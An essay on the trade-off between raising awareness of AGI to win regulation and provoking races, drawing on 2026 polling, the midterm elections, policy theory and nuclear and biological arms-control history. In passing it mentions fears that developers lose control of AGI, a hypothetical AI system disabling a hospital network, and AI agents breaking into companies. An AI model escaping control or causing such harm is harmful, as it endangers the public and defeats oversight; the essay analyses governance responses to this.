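# Raising awareness of AGI: what governance gains and how much racing it causes

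## What the dispute over AGI awareness is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Many researchers, including some at those companies, fear that its makers could lose control of it, or of the superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that might follow. People who want governments to act on this danger disagree about publicizing AGI. Laws and treaties on AGI seem to require that politicians and voters understand what is at stake. But a politician or executive who understands the stakes also has a reason to build AGI before someone else does.

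An adviser in a science ministry might have to decide whether to brief the minister on AGI. So far the minister thinks of AI as chatbots and electricity bills. A proper briefing would cover AGI's likely economic and military importance and the chance that nobody can control it. The minister might then draft a law requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. The minister might just as easily ask the treasury for a crash programme to get AGI before rival countries do, or do both. The adviser cannot know in advance how the minister will respond.

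The crash programme would be an example of racing, which means speeding up AI development or cutting precautions to be ahead of a rival. Both states and companies race. The harm a race does depends partly on timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive. A later government would have time to undo a reckless programme if AGI is forty years away, but probably not if it is four years away. The adviser also has to consider the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the briefing. If an AI company's lobbyist is meeting the minister next week, the minister will hear about AGI even if the adviser says nothing, and will hear the lobbyist's account first.

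### Attention as a hazard

A briefing that contains no secrets can still do harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission for a bomb. In an attention hazard, neither the data nor the idea has to be new, because someone can raise the risk merely by drawing attention to information that anyone could already have looked up.

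Drawing attention to a dangerous idea can help people who want to do damage, because they have to choose among countless methods, most of them poor. If a government talks constantly about its defences against viral attack, an enemy can infer that viruses are more promising than explosives. Bostrom therefore argues that it is a mistake to assume that further talk about an idea is harmless because the idea is already public, since the talk can increase its "salience".

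The enemy example doesn't fit AGI well, because the minister in the ministry case means well. But Bostrom also describes harm that nobody intends. He imagines a country with far better weapons than anyone else that invests heavily in the next generation. Its discoveries leak, perhaps faster as its lead grows. The lead ends up no bigger than before, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. People fear a similar outcome from a race to AGI.

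None of this is an argument for silence. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt will conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He grants that thinking about existential risks could do more harm than good, though he adds that one likes to believe the opposite. His paper catalogues ways information can do harm and sets aside how common or serious they are. The term "attention hazard" therefore identifies a possible harm of the briefing but doesn't help the adviser estimate its size.

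### Opinion and salience

Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's decisions, as distinct from what they think of it. In a district of 100 voters, 70 might want stricter rules on AI and 30 might not. Only one of the 70 would switch parties over the issue; the other 69 vote on prices, immigration or habit. Three of the 30 work for an AI company, and all three would switch. A legislator who follows majority opinion would support the rules, but one who wants to keep the seat would oppose them, because supporting them risks three votes and opposing them risks one.

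American polls from 2026 partly fit this pattern. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a national Reuters/Ipsos survey in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

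Those are all opinions, and what people bring up unprompted is a better guide to salience. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. The government or poor leadership was named by 28%, and the economy in general by 11%. Fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers and technology, Gallup's closest category to AI, which had reached its high for the year so far in April, at 1%. The July figure may be slightly low because Gallup could have counted fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment.

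After the November midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, head of a Republican polling firm, said that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, again at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Buchanan's respondents still placed AI companies and data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on) alongside health insurers and drug makers as industries for Democrats to crack down on.

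Other polls found data centres far more salient. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise puts the share who called AI data centres a major factor at over half. The gap between 1% and 56% is too large to be sampling error and most likely comes from the form of the question. Buchanan seems to have had people choose from a list of competing issues, while the exit pollsters had them rate data centres separately, so a voter could call several issues major factors. When voters had to name the most important issue in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten said the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving under a third for everything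 else.

The results show that people can hold a view without voting on it. Most Republicans told CBS News that they did not want a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. The same opinion was decisive where the data centre was the only thing on the ballot. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters can oppose a data centre in a local measure even if they care more about grocery prices, whereas a candidate takes positions on many issues and loses votes only over the salient ones.

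Views on data centres are also a poor proxy for views on AGI. Opponents in Georgia mostly gave the Atlanta Journal-Constitution local reasons: the environment, the quality of life nearby, water and electricity. The two are somewhat connected, since CBS News found that the voters opposed to data centres were those who think AI does more harm than good. But none of these pollsters measured how much AGI itself affects anyone's vote, and the effect is probably very small.

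These figures all measure public salience, which is salience among voters and shows up in votes, protests and survey answers about priorities. Elite salience, which is salience among officials, legislators, executives, investors and senior experts, can rise while public salience stays flat. If the adviser briefs the minister and the minister spends the next year on AGI, elite salience in that country has risen a good deal, but opinion polls won't show it.

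### Two positions that share most of their premises

One camp holds that no strong rule on AGI will pass without broad awareness. A strong rule seriously hurts somebody's interests, by delaying a company's product or asking a state to give up a capability it wants. Those who would lose know it and will lobby against the rule. A legislator needs a reason to take on that fight, and voters who agree with the rule but vote based on prices do not provide one. On this view, keeping quiet leaves AGI to the people who already care about it most, many of whom are building it.

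The opposing camp holds that awareness of AGI's power spreads faster than awareness of its danger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that listeners will not care about a warning unless they first believe that AI could be very powerful, but that its power is easier to grasp than its danger. Some people grasp only the power, so they ask who will build it first (the "competition frame") and never consider whether everyone could lose by rushing (the "caution frame").

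Karnofsky nonetheless favours spreading the message. In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, he concedes that dangerous AI might be further off if nobody had tried to raise awareness, but almost nobody would then know about the risks or be working on them, and on balance he thinks that world would be worse. Someone else could accept every step of his reasoning and put more weight on the lost time. In most of the dispute, both sides similarly agree that attention produces some regulation and some racing, but disagree about how much of each, and about how much good a law does compared with the harm of one more competitor.

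The argument predates the current AI boom. After two episodes of the BBC series *Doctor Who* in spring 2017 were about a misaligned AI and simulated minds, a contributor to an online forum on AI risk wondered whether people who feared AGI should try to keep it out of mainstream culture. The contributor reasoned that no government would compete for AGI as long as the public associated it with the *Terminator* films and laughed at it. If people came to believe that the first to build AGI could take over the world, an arms race would start sooner and safety research would have less time to catch up. The contributor was not sure of this, and noted that mainstream attention would also bring in safety researchers and public money.

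That last point is a difficulty for the proposal. Bostrom had already listed ridicule among his hazards, on the grounds that able researchers and their sponsors avoid subjects that attract cranks. If ridicule kept governments out of AGI, it presumably kept some good scientists out of AGI safety too. One reply on the forum was that nobody knew whether awareness among top politicians was more likely to lead to an arms race than to international cooperation. Another was that the forum could not influence mainstream opinion anyway, so the question had no practical importance.

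Whoever was right about the forum's influence, AGI can no longer be kept obscure. In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and by the autumn of 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had made advanced AI a subject of their talks. Trump's remarks show that a head of state's attention does little to settle how AI will be governed. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes, and in September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

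### Whether, among whom, and about what

People who argue over "raising awareness" are often answering different questions: whether to draw more attention to AI at all, whose attention to seek, and what to tell them. The 2017 exchange already mixed these up. One reply to the proposal for silence was that campaigners were spreading awareness of the risk and not of the capability, which is a point about content. Another suggestion was to educate AGI researchers and leave the general public alone, which is a point about audience. Either point could be right without settling whether more attention is good overall.

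The choice of audience matters because different people act differently on the same message. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky identifies people in and around government, especially in national security, as the most likely to hear "dangerous" and conclude that their country must build AGI first. He also prefers repeated conversations with people who know the speaker to viral messages, since listeners who can ask questions are more likely to understand the difficult half of the message.

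The content of the message matters just as much. Karnofsky is wary of telling people only that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He is nearly as wary of telling them that AI is dangerous without explaining how, because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one. One message he wants people to spread is that an AI could harm its own builders, which gives even the leader of a race a reason to slow down.

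The adviser can therefore refuse to write a newspaper article about AGI but agree to give a private briefing and spend most of it on loss of control. A campaigner can organise marches about jobs and data centres without ever mentioning AGI. Both would say they favour raising awareness of AI, but each might think the other's plan is a serious mistake.

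## How public and elite attention turns into AI law

Suppose an AI system disables a hospital network for two days. Newspapers cover little else that week, and a US Senate committee calls a hearing. A policy group has spent three years drafting a bill that would make developers submit their strongest systems to outside testing. It sends the draft to the committee's chair, who faces a hard re-election and wants voters to see her act. She introduces the bill, and the Senate passes it four months later.

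This process could fail at every step. Newspapers might lose interest before the hearing. The policy group might have a research report but no draft bill. The chair might belong to a party that dislikes regulation, or the bill might fall four votes short. Political scientists have studied this process for half a century and disagree about where it usually fails.

### Where attention gets lost

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed health and transport specialists in and around the American government. He concluded that officials notice problems, experts develop proposals, and the political mood shifts, all largely independently. A law becomes likely when the three line up, which he called a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one. Someone then has to attach a proposal to the problem, often one they have held for years while waiting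 for a suitable problem.

Windows for passing a law close quickly, because the event leaves the news, a sympathetic official changes jobs, or people feel they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts failure when nobody has a workable bill ready. In his interviews, presidents and legislators had the most influence over which problems the government took up, while little-known specialists had the most over which solutions were available. This suggests that a public campaign could put AI on the agenda without influencing what the bill contains.

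The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about the public. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle in which people ignore a problem for years, discover it with alarm, and assume that somebody can fix it without much sacrifice. Then they learn how much they would have to give up and gradually lose interest. Downs thought this was typical of problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and are too dull to stay in the news. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have yet suffered serious harm from it and 55% of Americans use it at least weekly (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). So far it doesn't fit the third well, because new incidents keep it in the news. If Downs is right, a bill that takes two years will reach the floor after most voters have stopped caring. But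 agencies that a government sets up during the alarm tend to outlast it, so a law passed quickly could have a lasting effect.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why policy on an issue can stay almost the same for decades and then change enormously in a few years. They argue that a small circle of officials, companies and friendly legislators usually runs policy on an industry, and that the industry's good public image protects this circle from most complaints. But if the image turns bad, opponents can take the issue to other committees, the courts and the states. Each new hearing brings more press coverage, which brings in more politicians.

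One of their main examples is American nuclear power. In the 1950s one agency and one congressional committee controlled it, and both wanted it to expand. Once coverage turned critical, other committees, judges and state regulators got involved, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors, though rising costs also contributed. An observer in 1965 would have seen scattered complaints and no change in policy. The theory gives little help in telling whether such pressure will eventually change policy.

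The nuclear case is a problem for people who want more attention on AGI, because attention also produced the agency that promoted reactors. The public of the 1950s was enthusiastic about nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones found that waves of enthusiasm tend to create institutions that serve an industry, and waves of criticism tend to break them up. On their account, a country that becomes excited about AGI might create a ministry to build it, and the ministry would outlast the excitement.

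### The case that awareness is the bottleneck

Advocates of public campaigning think there are a decent number of proposals but too little attention. One of them, a campaigner for a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI had worked almost entirely inside institutions, by joining companies or quietly advising officials, where they could only ask for changes. She compared this with animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat producers while others hold protests or film inside farms at night. Producers are more willing to sign agreements with the negotiators because they want to avoid the protests and filming. Similarly, she argued, an organisation that tests AI models depends on developers for access, but developers might ask for the tests if the public were angry enough.

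She also thought that silence would leave voters with only the AI companies' account. Some critics complained that slogans make poor laws. She replied that campaigners only have to say what a law should achieve, and that legislators and specialists will write it. Kingdon would probably agree about who writes it, but that means campaigners need specialists on their side before the policy window opens, or an industry lawyer may have the only draft.

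In 2025 a Washington lobbyist for AI safety laws reached a similar conclusion by considering AI executives' incentives. An executive who releases a model early gets much of the profit and prestige but bears little of any resulting harm. The lobbyist argued that people already understand this incentive well enough, and that changing it takes political effort more than further study. He wanted developers of billion-dollar models to check with an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before release. He estimated that American AI governance employed about three researchers for each advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. His group mostly expected legislators to reject its bills at first and kept them ready for a crisis, much as Kingdon would advise.

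In 2026, the head of a French think tank used the lobbyist's staffing figures (202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates) to put the ratio of researchers to advocates at 3.6 to one. By his count, only about ten of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance (under 1%) discussed human extinction, permanent disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence, although a looser count that includes any loss of control over AI gives about 7%. He also counted 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, a number that was doubling about every five and a half months, but he estimated that only about three treated it as a priority.

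Unlike the pause campaigner, he prefers repeated private meetings to marches, because he thinks between 100 and 1,000 officials, advisers and executives will settle how seriously governments take the problem. He doubts that a disaster would make those meetings unnecessary, because officials who have never connected AI with loss of control would see a frightening incident as a computer-security problem or as marketing.

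The counts show that few people lobby on AGI and few officials talk about losing control of it, but they are weaker evidence that more lobbying would produce laws. Both men are paid to do advocacy, and the think-tank head says readers should allow for this. A UN submission also shows only what its writers chose to include. The think-tank head describes a coalition of about ten groups that left every specific risk out of its joint submission for fear of being dismissed, though most of the groups had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. In the persuasion research he cites, ten-minute doorstep conversations, about the most effective method anyone has tested, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves far more often, but someone who doubts advocacy could take the same result as a reason to expect little from it.

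### The comparison with climate politics

Mass attention could also stall progress on an issue, because once a party has a position, more information can harden it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay prompted by early users' unsettling exchanges with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, cites work by Deborah Lynn Guber (2013) on global warming. About half of the American public became more sceptical that people were causing climate change as the evidence accumulated and experts converged. The essay explains this by arguing that people gain socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them, so arguments for their own side's view come to mind more easily.

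AI could become partisan in the same way. Party-line issues usually stall in Congress because one party rarely holds enough seats to pass a major law alone. Simplification makes this worse, since "pause AI" is easier to turn into a sign of party loyalty than a rule about testing thresholds. The pause campaigner accepted that this was the biggest danger in her plan. She imagined Donald Trump endorsing a pause and his opponents turning against it overnight. But she argued that politicians would make AI partisan whatever campaigners did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. The essay on AI scares is a little more hopeful, because when it appeared most people held weak opinions about AI that did not yet follow party lines. It advises campaigners to use the time to persuade people respectfully, and to avoid claims of near-certain doom, which make listeners dismiss the speaker.

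Quiet advocacy has also caused polarisation, without a mass movement. In a 2025 online discussion of the lobbyist's essays, one participant pointed out that safety advocates had mostly offered technical proposals to officials in the Biden administration. The administration adopted some of them, and that alone turned many Republicans against ideas they had no strong view on before. Others in the discussion thought the Republican opposition was shallow and would pass.

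By autumn 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed on AI, but much less than the comparison with climate would suggest. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* covers an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

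The AP-NORC poll is also relevant to the fear that awareness leads to racing. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing. So ordinary Americans mostly put caution ahead of competition, but governments and companies would be the ones racing.

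Opinion on data centres shows an early sign of sorting by party. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults, which found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that the issue won votes for Democrats. It's also possible that people who had already decided to vote Democratic adopted the party's view of data centres, which would look more like the start of what happened with climate.

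### How much voters cared in 2026

Most of the other disagreement between polls of AI's salience also comes from how the question is worded. A voter who cares a great deal about prices and a fair amount about AI will name prices when asked for her most important issue, but may include AI when asked for her top five.

Each row of the table compares AI with the economy or the cost of living under the same kind of question. The pick-one figures come from CNN's exit poll, as The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports it. Six other issues account for 100% of the answers, so AI was probably not an option. The AP-NORC figures on priorities for the next Congress are from KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026), and the exit-poll figure for the cost of living is from The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm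 elections*.

| Question | AI | Economy or cost of living | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the top problem, with no list | under 0.5% | 11% | Gallup, July |
| Pick one issue from a list | probably not offered | 39% | CNN exit poll, in The Blaze |
| Pick five issues from a list | 21% | 61% | Navigator Research, October |
| Rate each issue as a priority for Congress | about 40% | about 80% | AP-NORC, in KSAT |
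| Rate each issue as a factor in your vote | 56% (AI data centres) | nearly 90% | Exit polls, in Nazzaro and Frazin and The Standard |

The 56% looks much less dramatic next to the 90%, and AI trails in every question format. The Standard reports that a single firm, SSRS, ran the television networks' exit polls for a consortium of media outlets. The NBC, CBS and CNN figures probably come largely from the same interviews, so they are not independent checks on one another.

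Navigator Research's question is the most useful for tracking change because the firm repeated it. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue the firm tested grew as much that year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. Most of the increase came after August, when AI agents' break-ins at other companies were in the news and the fight over data centres was intensifying, and the poll can't separate their effects. It also can't isolate worry about AGI, because the most common concern, which 44% put in their top two, combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity.

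Polls provide good evidence that AI went from barely registering as a public concern to being a secondary concern for many people, but little evidence that it became a main one. People who rank an issue among their top five concerns may not change their vote because of it.

### The midterms as a test

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which groups spent heavily over AI policy. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and that ten of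 its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided. (A tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, found only $79 million of AI super PAC money in House and Senate races, so the groups' totals probably include other spending.)

Leading the Future's better record means very little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. A company can have good reason to support a sure winner, since a grateful legislator may take its calls, but the win doesn't show whether voters liked the company's position.

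The networks fought hardest in June's Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost, and an ambitious legislator could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law leads opponents to spend heavily against you. But Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

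Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that the group's only named Democratic funder later distanced himself from it. In the general election, the group spent over $4 million, its most in any competitive race, backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, even though the state is heavily Republican.

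None of this was much of a test of campaigning about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. Some smaller groups did attack candidates over their records on AI, but they did so in a year when Democrats were gaining ground for other reasons. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump in which the economy hurt his party most.

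### From an election to a law

The election changed who can act in the window. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress. Two of the new House members, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote major state AI laws, so they bring drafts and experience defending them. Legislators may also have changed their minds about what voters will punish. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear the industry's money. He has an interest in members believing this, but if enough of them do, it could affect their votes whether or not it is true.

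Passing a federal law is still much harder than blocking one. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. This means 41 senators can usually block a bill. Trump opposes slowing AI down, partly because he fears that China would gain, so a strict bill would probably need many Republican votes. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the Senate after the election, and it helps explain why a group might buy goodwill in dozens of safe seats.

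That goodwill may be unreliable. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he has backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. On the other side, Public First helped elect Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Votes by members like these on a bill that would burden the industry will be better evidence of the effect of public attention than either group's count of winners.

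## Whether international agreements need leaders who grasp the stakes

Even a strict American law would bind only the companies that American courts can reach. If Congress made them wait a year before training a more capable system, Chinese companies could use that year to catch up, and members of Congress know this. Many people who fear AGI therefore want an agreement between governments. A head of government can usually start talks or refuse them without asking voters, so the argument for raising awareness becomes mostly an argument for raising it among political leaders.

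### What a state would have to give up

Governments give up very little by holding talks about AI, as Trump and Xi did in 2026, but they could have to give up a great deal under a binding agreement. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss rules that range from compulsory safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty to delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its plan involves locating the world's existing AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI, and bringing them under monitoring in stages.

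In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop advanced AI development on demand. They hope for a halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and expect humanity to lose control by default if someone builds superintelligence soon.

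Two rival states that signed such an agreement would each forgo the weapons, medicines and economic growth that the next generation of AI would have brought. Each would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, some of which may also serve its army, and trust that inspectors would discover a secret data centre in the other country early enough to do something about it. Somebody would then have to punish the cheating state, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for how, beyond severe economic sanctions.

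A minister who associates AI mainly with chatbots and electricity bills would not agree to this. Barnett and Scher largely accept that. They want the off switch to be ready when the political will to use it exists, and their open research questions include how to create a common understanding of the risks. Building the switch may take less conviction than using it because, as they point out, a government could want one for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

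"Leaders must grasp the stakes" can mean that they must believe AGI is possible, believe it endangers their own country, or face pressure at home to act. The difference matters because a leader who believes only that AGI is possible has a reason to race. Nobody has signed a treaty restricting AGI, so the evidence has to come from agreements on other dangerous technologies.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, leaders knew that atomic bombs worked. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), many people expected any future major war to bring atomic attacks that would wipe out cities and kill millions. Scientists who had worked on the bomb organised a campaign for international control. That March, consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave the State Department a plan for a United Nations authority to own and run all mining and refining of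 bomb material. The United States would gradually hand over its own bombs. The consultants proposed this because they thought inspections alone would fail.

The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the official American version at the UN in June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviets would take the first risk by revealing secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could walk away. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the Americans to take the first risk instead. He proposed a ban under which they would destroy their bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators.

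In December ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and within another decade the world had more than 10,000 warheads.

Leaders were well aware of the atomic bomb, but they understood the stakes differently and reached no agreement to control it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how the bomb became entrenched. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, reports that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Stalin certainly took the bomb seriously, since the Soviet programme sped up after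 Hiroshima. Both men thought the bomb endangered their country mainly in the other's hands, and the obvious remedy was to have more bombs. An agreement on AGI would probably need leaders to hold a stronger belief, that AGI endangers their country even if their country builds it.

### Why a shared danger turns into a rival's threat

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, thought that great powers repeatedly make this substitution. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation on securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Those measures depend on whose survival people have in mind. The great powers may be able to agree on drastic steps together if their leaders think about humanity's survival, but leaders who think about their nation's survival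 put its power ahead of the common danger. Sears argues that cooperation fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared threat.

He names three influences on which fear prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which groups at home have the power and interest to promote each version, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. A briefing like the science adviser's could change a leader's beliefs but can do little about the balance of power. In 1946 the superpowers were already in conflict over much of the world, so a better-informed Truman might still have failed.

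Sears studied atomic energy, biological weapons, and AI from 2014 onward. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a race for superintelligence between the United States and China. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's distinction between fear for humanity and fear for the nation to the series, and argues that describing AI as a national struggle makes that struggle more likely. One difficulty with Sears's theory is that leaders often talk about humanity and the nation in the same speech, which makes it hard to tell which fear prevailed. Inferring the answer from whether they signed an agreement would make the theory true by definition.

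### Treaties that followed public alarm

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and a crew member died. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Parents who knew little about nuclear strategy could understand this danger, and protests spread. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which nearly led to nuclear war, gave John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev a further reason to negotiate.

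In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Atmospheric tests needed no inspections, since each side could detect the other's from abroad.

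The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear testing but not the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Public pressure probably helped produce the treaty, but the public had mostly feared fallout, which was the part of the problem the treaty solved. Similarly, public fear of losing jobs to AI might lead to a law about jobs that leaves the other risks of AI unaddressed.

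The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s was more ambitious, asking both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, roughly seven in ten Americans supported a freeze in polls, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. Polls at the time showed the same gap between opinion and salience as polls about AI. The lock-in article cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about.

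In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nevertheless signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors onto each other's bases. It's hard to say how much of this the protesters achieved. They made it harder for Reagan to avoid talks, but he also dreaded nuclear war himself. The terms resembled an offer he had made in 1981, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The change of Soviet leader in 1985 seems to have mattered at least as much as the New York protests.

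### Agreements that owed more to specialists

No comparable movement demanded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Americans were angry about chemical weapons, especially after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968, but they paid little separate attention to biological ones. Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after officials and scientists had argued that it added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that cheap biological weapons would help weaker states. Their fear was for the national interest, and it was mild because Nixon did not expect to use the weapons he was giving up.

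The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to Sears, Belfield (2023) doubts that the convention should count as a success, since the Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest ever. He suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great powers agreeing. In 1972 the superpowers limited these defences, partly because specialists on both sides had come to think that building them would only provoke the other into building more missiles. That agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

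The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Attention then faded until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, 24 countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened this to a full phase-out.

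Leaders had unusually little to lose by limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used American government figures to argue that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, which would mean it barely needed to trust other countries.

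### What the record can and cannot support

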